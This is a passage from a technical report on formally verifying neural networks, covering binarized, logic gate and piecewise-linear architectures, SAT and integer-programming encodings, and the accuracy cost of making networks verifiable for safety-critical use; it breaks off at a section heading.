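# The performance cost of verifiable neural networks in safety-critical systems

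## What are discrete and piecewise-linear networks, and what does it mean to verify one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set in training by fitting the function to examples. Designers choose the network's structure but not its detailed behaviour, so reading the design does not reveal what a trained network will output on an input outside the examples. For most uses, engineers judge a network by testing it on a large set of inputs. Where a wrong output could kill people, as when a network helps to steer a vehicle, they would prefer a mathematical proof, but such proofs are slow or infeasible to compute for large networks of ordinary design.

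Some networks are easier to reason about because they consist of simpler parts: neurons that output only 0 or 1, logic gates, or functions made of straight-line pieces. These networks may be less accurate, or may need to be bigger to reach the same accuracy. Weighing this tradeoff requires knowing what the parts are and what a proof about them covers.

### One neuron, three activation functions

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a layer's computation as z<sub>i</sub> = σ<sub>i</sub>(W<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i−1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>), where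 layer i has outputs z<sub>i</sub>, weights W<sub>i</sub>, biases b<sub>i</sub> and activation function σ<sub>i</sub>. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Activation functions let the network compute more complex functions, but they also cause most of the difficulty in proving anything about it, since its other operations are only multiplication by constants and addition.

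For example, a neuron might have three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, and compute the sum s = x1 + x2 − x3. If its activation function is a step, the neuron outputs 1 when s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to both sides of the condition s ≥ 1 gives x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≥ 2, and 1 − x3 equals 1 exactly when x3 is 0. So the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three statements "x1", "x2" and "not x3" are true. A program for solving logic problems can handle this count of true statements directly.

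A ReLU neuron replaces the step with the function max(0, s). If s is negative, the output is 0, and otherwise it is s itself. The neuron is linear in each case, meaning that its output is a constant or a weighted sum of the inputs.

The third version uses GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as a high-performing alternative to ReLU. Its formula is s·Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below s. GELU stays close to ReLU but is curved, so no finite list of linear cases describes it exactly.

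| Sum s | Step (1 if s ≥ 1) | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.95 |

Anyone could check all three versions by hand on the eight possible inputs. The difference matters once the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, as the brightness of a pixel can. The step neuron still outputs one of two values, and the ReLU neuron still has two cases, one on each side of the plane x1 + x2 = x3. A proof about the GELU neuron has to handle the curve, usually by enclosing it between simpler functions.

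The three functions are more closely related than the table suggests. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) treats Φ(s) as the probability that the input s clears a randomly placed threshold. Under this interpretation, GELU outputs the input multiplied by that probability, and ReLU is the special case in which the threshold is fixed at zero. A step function loses information because it outputs only whether the input cleared the threshold, not by how much.

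### The architectures

A threshold network consists of step neurons, the oldest kind of artificial neuron (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), whose weights may be any real numbers. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021) proved in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* that these networks compute exactly the piecewise constant functions, which divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and give one fixed output in each. Two hidden layers are enough for any such function. With enough regions, a piecewise constant function can approximate a smooth one as closely as desired over a bounded range, so using step neurons does not in principle limit accuracy. The practical difficulties are the number of neurons needed and the training. Standard training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, but a step function has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, so researchers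 have to train with a substitute slope.

A binarized network is a threshold network whose weights are also restricted, to −1 and +1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a chain of blocks, each with a weighted sum, a rescaling step called batch normalization and a final cut to one of two values. The rescaling uses real-valued constants, but after training these only move the threshold or reverse the direction of the comparison. Narodytska and colleagues let neurons output −1 or +1. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses 0 and 1 instead, and also allows weights of zero, which remove a connection. The example neuron above has weights 1, 1 and −1, which both papers allow. Engineers first adopted binarized networks to save memory and energy on small devices,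 and the advantage for proofs was a by-product.

Logic gate networks replace weighted sums with layers of gates that each take two bits and return one (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*). Two bits have four combinations, and a gate can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR. In the standard design, the wiring is random and fixed, and training only picks the gate at each position. The network needs no separate activation function because most gates are already non-linear. Four gates reproduce the step neuron above. The first computes "x1 and x2", the second computes "x1 or x2", the third combines the second's output with "not x3" using AND, and the fourth joins the outputs of the first and third using OR.

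The choice among 16 gates is all-or-nothing, so again it can't be trained directly. As *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a smooth function stands in for each gate during training (the product a·b for "a and b", for instance), and each position holds a weighted mixture of all 16. After training, each position keeps only the gate with the highest weight. The inputs must also be converted to bits, commonly with a thermometer code, which replaces a number with a row of bits showing whether it is above, say, one quarter, one half and three quarters. Each class has its own group of output bits, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most ones.

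Until recently, adding layers to these networks did little to improve their accuracy. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, traced part of the problem to the random wiring, which mixes the training signals of different outputs. They rewired the network so that every gate receives one bit from the previous layer and one directly from the original input, and accuracy on three image datasets then kept rising up to 150 layers. Any figure for the accuracy lost by using logic gates therefore applies only to a particular design and year.

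A piecewise-linear network uses an activation function made of straight-line pieces, most often ReLU. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification*, list several others, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. They also include the unit step, which has two flat pieces with a jump between them, though it is clearer to treat networks of step neurons separately, as threshold networks. Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network with n of them has at most 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of cases. This number is finite, which makes exact analysis possible, but it can be enormous. ReLU was already popular for reasons unrelated to verification, so a designer who uses it has not necessarily given up anything to make the network verifiable.

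Any network with a curved activation function is a smooth network. Such functions include GELU, the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1), and softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Language models use softmax to set how much each earlier word counts, and many use GELU or a closely related function elsewhere.

### What a verifier proves

Verifying a network means determining whether a stated property holds for every input in a given set. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the property is that if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. Someone has to choose X and Y, and the proof applies only to those sets.

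The standard example is robustness to small changes of the input. For an image x<sub>0</sub>, X contains every image in which no pixel differs from x<sub>0</sub> by more than a small amount ε, and Y contains every output in which the class of x<sub>0</sub> still has the highest score. If the implication holds, no change within the limit can alter the answer. The same property can be checked on the example neuron with the step activation, allowing at most one input to flip. At the input (1, 1, 0) the sum is 2, and any single flip lowers it to 1, so the output stays 1 and the neuron is robust there. At (1, 0, 0) the sum is 1, and flipping x1 lowers it to 0, which changes the output. The input (0, 0, 0) is therefore a counterexample, a permitted input that violates the property.

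Robustness around one input is a local property, but researchers also verify broader ones. Narodytska and colleagues check whether two networks give the same output on all inputs, which matters when an engineer has compressed a network to fit a small device. Kresse and colleagues verify global robustness, which requires that for every pair of similar inputs, if the network is confident enough about one, it gives the other the same class.

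A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true really holds. Papers differ more on what completeness means. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. A program that only searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none would meet this definition, although it is not sound. The definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) is more demanding and more useful for comparing architectures: a complete verifier produces either a proof or a counterexample, for any network, in finite time. From here on, "complete verifier" has this second meaning, and the verifier is assumed to be sound. Because the time needed can be finite but very long, researchers in practice set a time limit and record which questions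 are still open when it expires.

Incomplete verifiers gain speed by giving up the guarantee of a definite answer. Many of them track the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a verifier that stores only the two ranges must allow for any difference from −1 to 1. If the property requires the difference to stay below one half, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true.

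A verifier is normally called sound if its guarantees hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. But computers round numbers, and Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound in this sense and still fail to bound the output of the program that runs the network.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Verified accuracy, which Jia and Rinard call "verifiable accuracy", is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved that no permitted change alters the answer. If the two inputs tried on the example neuron were the whole test set, and 1 were the right answer for both, clean accuracy would be 100% and verified accuracy 50%. Verified accuracy means little without the size of the permitted change. It can be low because the network is fragile, or because the verifier was too weak or ran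 out of time. When two architectures are checked with different verifiers, a gap in verified accuracy can reflect differences between the verifiers as well as between the networks.

Unlike verification, testing can show that a network violates a property, by finding a counterexample, but it can't guarantee that the property holds for inputs nobody tried. Those inputs are usually far too many to test. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, if each pixel may keep its grey level or move one level up or down, there are 3<sup>784</sup> variants, a number with 375 digits. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

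An explanation shows why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. For the step neuron at (1, 1, 0), one exact explanation is that x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, because these two values force the output to 1 whatever x2 is. Such a set of features is called a sufficient reason. Confirming it takes a small proof over the possible values of x2, but the explanation concerns a single decision and does not show that the decision was right. A robustness proof can cover every variant of an image without identifying which pixels mattered.

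### Safety-critical systems and assurance levels

Whether a network is worth verifying depends on what happens when it is wrong. *Safety Critical*, a page by the engineers' association IEEE, applies the term to systems, functions or components whose failure could directly cause death, serious injury, major property damage or major environmental harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, uses it more narrowly, for functions whose failure when needed would be catastrophic. NASA requires a hazard analysis to determine whether software is safety-critical. Its definition includes software that detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action, and software that limits the damage after a hazardous event has occurred.

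An assurance level is the rigour that a regulator demands of a component, set by how bad its failure would be. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity, and DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, has a matching level for each. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists level A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for failures with no effect on safety. The FAA accepts the standard as one way to show compliance but does not require it, according to its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*. A network's level depends on what it is used for, so the same image classifier could be at level E if it sorts passengers' holiday photographs and at level A if the aircraft cannot land safely without it.

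### The auditability tax

"Auditability tax" here means the performance lost, or the resources spent to avoid losing it, when a designer chooses an architecture because it can be checked. It is not an established metric and has no standard unit. For example, a checkable network might be two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one of the same size, or it might match the ordinary network's accuracy but need three times as many neurons, and therefore more hardware.

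"Auditability" usually means something broader than verifiability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. That assessment covers documentation and governance as well as the network itself. The performance cost discussed in this report concerns only the part of auditability that depends on the network's architecture.

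The nearest existing term is the "interpretability tax", which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests in a footnote for the performance that a model may lose by being understandable by design. An older, related term is the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making an AI system behave as its makers or the law require. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that this burden could turn out to be negative, making it a "subsidy", and the same could be true of checkable architectures. Only measurement can show whether a given restriction reduces performance on a given task, although, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes, people have long worried that human-understandable constraints necessarily reduce a model's capability.

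## How is a network with binary activations proved to meet a requirement?

Every neuron in a binarized network outputs one of two values, so a verifier can rewrite the network as a logical formula whose variables are each true or false. The verifier then adds a description of the permitted inputs and the condition that the network violates the requirement. A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver looks for values that make the combined formula true. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the requirement holds for every permitted input.

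### From a neuron to a count

The translation first removes the decimals in batch normalization, the step that rescales each weighted sum before the neuron outputs one of two values. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron has two inputs p and q, each −1 or +1, and computes p − q − 0.5. Batch normalization subtracts a mean of −0.1, divides by 2, multiplies by 0.12 and adds 0.1. The neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, which happens when p − q ≥ −1.27. Because p − q is always a whole number, this condition is equivalent to p − q ≥ −1.

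Let P be 1 if p is +1 and 0 if p is −1, so that p = 2P − 1. Define Q from q in the same way. The condition becomes 2P − 2Q ≥ −1. Halving it and adding 1 to both sides gives P + (1 − Q) ≥ 0.5. The left-hand side is a whole number, so this is the same as P + (1 − Q) ≥ 1. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least one of the statements "P" and "not Q" is true.

The general rule is simplest when the inputs are 0 or 1. After training, batch normalization only multiplies the weighted sum by a constant k and adds a constant c, so the neuron outputs 1 when k(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>) + c ≥ 0. Each input x with weight +1 gives the literal "x", and each with weight −1 gives the literal "not x" (a literal is a variable or its negation). Inputs with weight 0 have no effect. Because −x = (1 − x) − 1, the weighted sum equals the number of true literals minus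 m, where m is the number of weights equal to −1. If k is positive, the neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when the number of true literals is at least m − c/k, rounded up. If k is negative, it outputs 1 exactly when that number is at most m − c/k, rounded down.

This translation is exact. If the deployed program compares whole-number counts with the same thresholds, the proof applies to the program itself, and the rounding errors that can undermine proofs about real-valued networks do not arise.

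The last layer needs slightly different treatment because it produces scores instead of bits. To express that class A outscores class B, the verifier subtracts one weighted sum from the other. Inputs with equal weights in both sums cancel, and the rest form another count. This only works if the two scores share a scale, so Jia and Rinard used one scaling constant for the whole last layer instead of one per class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a small network reached 55.22% clean accuracy with this restriction and 54.74% without it.

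### Permitted inputs and the negated requirement

Pixels have many brightness levels, so they must also be converted into bits. Narodytska and colleagues added a layer in front of the network that reduces each pixel to one bit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jia and Rinard instead round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step and encode the result as a thermometer code. A pixel whose permitted levels run from a to b takes b − a bits, and an extra rule excludes rows of bits that are not valid codes.

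Jia and Rinard round pixel brightness in coarse steps. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the step is 0.61 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which leaves at most three levels per pixel. This step is slightly more than twice the largest change they permit, 0.3 in either direction, so each pixel crosses at most one rounding boundary and adds at most one free bit to the search. Because the rounding is part of the network, a proof still covers every brightness between the levels. They tried a few step sizes and saw no noticeable effect on test accuracy, although digits are an easy case because they are already mostly black and white.

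The robustness formula requires three conditions to hold together: every pixel is within its permitted range, every neuron's output matches its count, and some wrong class outscores the right one. Other requirements change only the third condition. Jia and Rinard combined two digit classifiers into a system that rejects an input when they disagree, so a successful attack must lead both networks to the same wrong class. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, attacks succeeded on 33.58% of test images against one network and 22.41% against the other, but on only 17.21% against the pair. The solver took an average of 0.003 seconds per image to determine whether an attack on the pair existed.

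### A search by hand

A network of three neurons is enough to show how the solver works. It has inputs x1, x2 and x3, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and an output y:

| Neuron | Outputs 1 when | As a count |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | at least 1 of "x1", "x2" |
| h2 | x2 − x3 ≥ 0 | at least 1 of "x2", "not x3" |
| y | h1 + h2 ≥ 2 | at least 2 of "h1", "h2" |

For the input (1, 1, 0), all three neurons output 1. The requirement is that y stays 1 if at most one input flips. At (1, 1, 0), the statements "x1", "x2" and "not x3" are all true, and each flip makes one of them false, so the permitted inputs are those that make at least two of the three true. The negated requirement is y = 0.

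The solver first derives whatever the counts force, which at the start is nothing. It then has to guess:

1. It provisionally sets h1 to 0.
2. The count for h1 must now fail, so x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.
3. Two of the three input statements are false, but the permitted inputs need at least two true ones. This is a conflict.
4. The conflict depended on no guess except h1 = 0, so the solver permanently records that h1 = 1.
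5. With y = 0 and h1 = 1, the count for y forces h2 = 0.
6. The count for h2 must fail, so x2 = 0 and x3 = 1.
7. Again two of the three input statements are false. This time there is no guess left to undo, so no permitted input violates the requirement.

If the requirement allowed two flips, at least one of the input statements would have to be true, and step 3 would not produce a conflict. The solver would deduce x3 = 0, find that all the counts agree, and return (0, 0, 0) as a counterexample.

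Modern solvers use this method on formulas with millions of variables. This is feasible mainly because the solver records the cause of each conflict (step 4). In a large formula, a recorded fact usually has the form "at least one of these guesses is wrong", and it rules out every later combination that includes all of those guesses.

### Why the first encodings were slow

Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of literals of which at least one must be true, so Narodytska and colleagues used a sequential counter to break each count down into clauses. For every position i and every number j up to the threshold, the counter has an extra variable meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true", and clauses tie each variable to its neighbours. A neuron with n inputs and threshold b needs about n × b extra variables, or about 5,000 for 100 inputs and a threshold of 50.

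Their network for MNIST had 500 hidden neurons and 95.7% clean accuracy. Across MNIST and two harder variants, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, the solver settled 180 of 200 MNIST images when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255. On digits with photographic backgrounds, it settled 191 of 200 images at one grey level and proved 138 of them robust. At five grey levels, it settled only 104, of which 3 were robust and 101 were not, and returned no answer for the other 96.

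### What Jia and Rinard changed

Jia and Rinard made one change to the solver and three to how the networks are trained. They tested each change separately, though their figures come from single training runs.

Their solver, MiniSatCS, accepts counts directly. For each neuron it keeps a running total of the literals known to be true and known to be false, and it draws conclusions from these totals as in the example above, so it needs no extra variables. In average solving time, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster than three other solvers on the same networks. The largest gain was over a standard solver working with clauses, and the smallest was over RoundingSat, which already handles inequalities between sums of bits. The benefit therefore comes largely from avoiding clauses, which other solvers can also do.

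Training can also make the formulas smaller by setting many weights to zero. The usual method does this to weights that are already close to zero, but it removes a much larger share of the weights in some layers than in others. In a small network for MNIST, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer. That layer is convolutional, so it applies the same few weights at every position in the image, and each weight that remains makes many counts longer. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number whose sign determines whether the weight is kept. With BinMask, 84% of all weights were zero, including 91% of those in the first layer. Average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

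BinMask did not help on a larger network trained without any defence against attacks. Verification took more than 40 minutes per image on average with either method, and the solver ran out of time on more than two thirds of the images. The obstacle was the neurons' thresholds, which averaged well over 100. A neuron that needs 100 true literals out of 200 is hard to predict until the solver has fixed most of its inputs, whereas the solver soon settles a neuron that needs only 3.

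Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty during training for every threshold above 5. They measured its effect on large networks also trained to resist attacks that change pixels by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a standard search for harmful changes.

| Dataset | Penalty strength | Mean threshold | Mean solving time (s) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
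|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.88% | 89.23% | not measured |
| MNIST | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 | 97.37% | 87.60% | not measured |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 96.97% | 87.82% | 69.04% |
| MNIST | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.26% | 87.82% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 123.8 | 206 | 53.91% | 15.32% | not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.80% | 27.06% | 19.28% |
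| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 | 38.75% | 26.22% | 18.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |

The strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on MNIST and 18.7 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty lowered it by 13.1 points and produced nearly all of the gain in speed. Raising the penalty from weakest to strongest reduced clean accuracy by another 5.6 points and added less than one point of verified accuracy.

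The 18.7-point drop can't all be attributed to verification, because the penalty also made the CIFAR-10 network more robust. Accuracy under attack rose from 15% to about 25%, and training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy in ordinary networks too. Networks that Jia and Rinard trained without any defence give a better comparison. In those networks, the penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.46% to 63.18% and cut average solving time from 300 seconds to 1.4 seconds. On MNIST, it lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

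Exact verification also showed that testing can overstate a network's robustness. Attacks normally follow the slope of the network's error, so against step neurons they need a substitute slope, just as training does. With a common substitute, a CIFAR-10 network appeared to withstand attack on 22.79% of images, but exact verification found that the true figure was 11.13%. Jia and Rinard then adjusted the substitute during training to make the attacks as strong as possible, and in the last stages they added counterexamples found by the verifier. This raised verified accuracy to 22.55%, while accuracy under attack was 26.41%.

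With all the changes, verification took well under a second per image. ReLU networks of the same layout took hundreds to thousands of times longer to verify, but they were more accurate on unperturbed images.

### Checking the solver's answer

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The answer "no counterexample exists" is harder to trust, because a bug in the solver could make it overlook one. Most SAT solvers therefore write each fact they record to a log, and a separate, simpler program checks that it follows from the previous ones. In the hand example, the log would contain the fact h1 = 1, and the checker would confirm it by assuming h1 = 0 and repeating steps 2 and 3. But the standard log formats can't express reasoning about counts, so nobody could check MiniSatCS's answers this way.

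Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that handles counts natively and produces proof logs, extending the log format to match. They also wrote a checker and proved it correct down to its machine code. They tested the tools on 960 robustness questions about binarized networks, 125 of which had no counterexample. With a limit of 500 seconds, the new tools solved and certified 124 of the 125 (99%). The best existing combination of tools, which used clauses, solved and certified 77 (62%). RoundingSat solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 of those proofs in time.

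During development, the checking revealed a bug in the new solver. In some cases the solver rewrote a count in terms of the opposite literals but kept tracking the original ones, which led to false conclusions. The bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

### Counting the violations

In that test set, 835 of the 960 questions had a counterexample. This is normal for a trained network, and it limits what an engineer can learn from a yes-or-no answer. A network that fails on one permitted input in a billion gets the same answer as one that fails on half of them.

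Yang and colleagues also estimate how many violating inputs there are. Their program adds random conditions to the formula, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If n solutions are left after m conditions, the estimate is n × 2<sup>m</sup>. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The program produced fully certified estimates for 86% of the 960 questions, compared with 4% for the earlier method based on clauses.

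A verifier can use a decision diagram to count exactly how many inputs lead to a given answer. The diagram is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time, always in the same order, and merges any branches that continue identically. Once the diagram exists, counting is quick. A single neuron gives a small diagram, because the diagram only has to track how many literals have been true so far. A neuron that needs at least k true literals out of n takes about k × (n − k) nodes. The diagrams become large when the verifier combines neurons and layers.

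*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons in this way, as long as the set of permitted inputs was small. For a network with 100 inputs and 77% accuracy on MNIST, building the diagram took 2.7 seconds when up to two input bits could flip, 86 seconds with up to three and 1,599 seconds with up to four. There are only about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four bits out of 100, so a computer could also get the exact count by running the network on each one.

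Covering all possible inputs is much harder. For a network with 36 inputs, the diagrams had 153 million nodes. A network with 64 inputs and just 10 hidden neurons exceeded the eight-hour time limit. These networks were also too small for practical use, with accuracies of 27% and 49%. But when a diagram can be built, it supports exact explanations as well as counts.

### Alternatives to logic formulas

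Integer programming expresses each neuron as a pair of linear inequalities over variables that must be 0 or 1, then maximizes a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If the maximum is zero or less, the network is robust. To avoid trying every combination, the solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper bound on the true maximum. This bound is loose for binarized networks because a neuron with a fractional value can satisfy inequalities that a neuron restricted to 0 or 1 could not.

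Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tightened the bound by working through the network layer by layer. They first identified neurons whose output is the same for every permitted input, then pairs of neurons that cannot take certain values together, and added these facts as constraints. They tested the method on nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers, on problems chosen to be near the limit of what the solvers could handle. It solved 431 of 445 problems within an hour each, compared with 376 without the added constraints. Typical solving time fell from 212 to 25.5 seconds.

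Integer programming can limit the total change to an image as easily as the change to each pixel. For the most accurate of the nine networks, which had an error rate of 2.3%, Kim and Luedtke verified robustness up to a total change of 3.88 on average, equivalent to turning about four of the 784 pixels from black to white. This guarantee is modest, but the older method, which solves a separate problem for each wrong class, reached only 0.64.

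The methods described so far all rely on inputs that take a limited number of values. In a control system the inputs may be speeds or angles, and rounding them can lower accuracy. Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability*, work with the continuous inputs directly. They represent the permitted inputs as a geometric shape with flat sides and compute how each layer changes it. When a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative within the shape, they cut the shape in two where the sum is zero. This method is exact, but n neurons can produce up to 2<sup>n</sup> pieces. A faster version keeps the shape whole and lets the neuron output anything between −1 and 1. Any proof it gives is still valid, but it can fail to give an answer.

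On a network of 220 neurons, the exact version was up to 3,600 times faster than Marabou, and the approximate version was up to 5,700 times faster. Marabou is a general-purpose verifier that also accepts continuous inputs. Both versions were slower than Jia and Rinard's tool, which verifies networks that round their inputs. The speed of binarized verification therefore depends at least partly on coarse inputs, as well as on binary neurons.

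### Logic gate networks and pairs of inputs

A logic gate network is easier to translate because its gates involve no counting. If gate g computes "a and b", three clauses describe it: "a or not g", "b or not g", and "g or not a or not b". No two-input gate needs more than four clauses, so 900 gates need at most 3,600. Only the output requires counting, because the verifier has to compare the number of ones in each class's group. Kresse and colleagues make this comparison with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of gates that moves all the ones in a group to the front. Comparing two sorted groups position by position then shows which has more ones.

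They used this encoding to prove global robustness, which concerns all pairs of similar inputs, and a fairness property of the same kind. For robustness, the numerical features of the two inputs may differ by a few steps. For fairness, the inputs must differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity and agree in everything else. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each input. It requires the inputs to be similar in the relevant sense, the network to be confident about the first, and the two predicted classes to differ. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the ones in the output. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network gives both inputs the same class in every similar pair where it is confident about the first.

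Kresse and colleagues tested three-layer networks with 50 to 300 gates per layer on five tabular datasets about credit, income, law school and criminal justice. They looked for the lowest confidence above which the property holds, which takes several solver queries per network. For two example networks, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds. The full fairness experiments had an eight-hour limit. The method succeeded within it on four datasets at every network size, but mostly failed above 100 gates per layer on the fifth, German Credit, which has the most features. Run time depended mainly on the size of the output layer, because a larger output layer requires more sorting. Larger output layers also improved accuracy. On one income dataset, the largest output layer reached 83.4%, while adding gates only to the earlier layers gave 82.6%.

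Some of the robustness guarantees apply to no inputs. On the same income dataset, when numerical features could differ by four or five steps, the property held only above a confidence that no input reached. Kresse and colleagues checked for and marked these cases, which would not have been apparent from a report that the property holds.

### How hard the problem remains

Verifying networks with binary neurons is NP-hard in general, because a two-layer binarized network can represent any SAT problem if zero weights are allowed. Each first-layer neuron represents one clause by checking that at least one of the clause's literals is true. A second-layer neuron then checks that all the clauses are true, using the number of clauses as its threshold. Asking whether any input makes the network output 1 therefore amounts to solving the SAT problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt,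 no verification method can be fast on every such network. The same argument applies to logic gate networks.

The short run times therefore reflect how the networks were trained. Jia and Rinard's large MNIST network took 0.005 seconds per image or more than 40 minutes, depending on the threshold penalty, even though the layout and solver were the same. Run time also depends on the size of the permitted change. A small network trained to withstand changes of 0.1 took about 180 times longer to verify at 0.3, while one trained for 0.3 was quick at both. A binarized network trained without verification in mind may be slow to verify.

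Many practical networks store weights and activations as whole numbers of, for example, eight bits, which places them between binary and real-valued networks. Verifying such a network bit for bit can be harder still. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that the general problem, in which numbers can be extremely long, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and it includes all of NP. If the length is fixed at eight bits, running the network still checks a counterexample quickly, so the problem stays in NP. But the formulas grow, because every addition and multiplication becomes its own circuit. Narodytska and colleagues expected that their encoding could in principle extend to such networks but would scale even less well.

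## How are piecewise-linear and smooth networks verified, and where do the proofs fall short?

Each ReLU neuron is either "off", when it outputs 0, or "on", when it outputs its weighted sum. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A verifier can then check whether any permitted input produces those states and violates the requirement. For robustness and similar properties, this check involves only linear inequalities, so linear programming, a standard optimization method, can do it quickly.

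Networks usually have too many combinations of neuron states to try one by one, so practical verifiers first compute rough limits on each neuron's sum. If the sum can't change sign within the permitted inputs, the neuron has only one possible state. The verifier splits the problem into on and off cases only when these limits are too loose to settle the requirement, and only for neurons that could be in either state.

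### One split by hand

The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a network with two hidden neurons. Its output is the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5.

A verifier that stores only each neuron's range, a method called interval bounds, finds that each of the two neurons outputs something between 0 and 1, so it limits their sum to between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove the requirement, because the two neurons are never both positive. Splitting on the first neuron solves the problem:

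- If the first neuron is on, x is between 0 and 1. The first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the total is between 0 and 1.
- If the first neuron is off, x is between −1 and 0. The first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the total is again between 0 and 1.

The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for every permitted x. In this example, one split also determined the other neuron's state. In larger networks, one split usually determines the states of only some other neurons, so the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

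Antal and colleagues describe a ReLU version of the star method for binarized networks. It makes the same splits by cutting a geometric shape in two at every undecided neuron (one that could be either on or off). A faster version avoids the cuts by replacing each undecided neuron's graph with a triangle that encloses it.

### Bound propagation and branching

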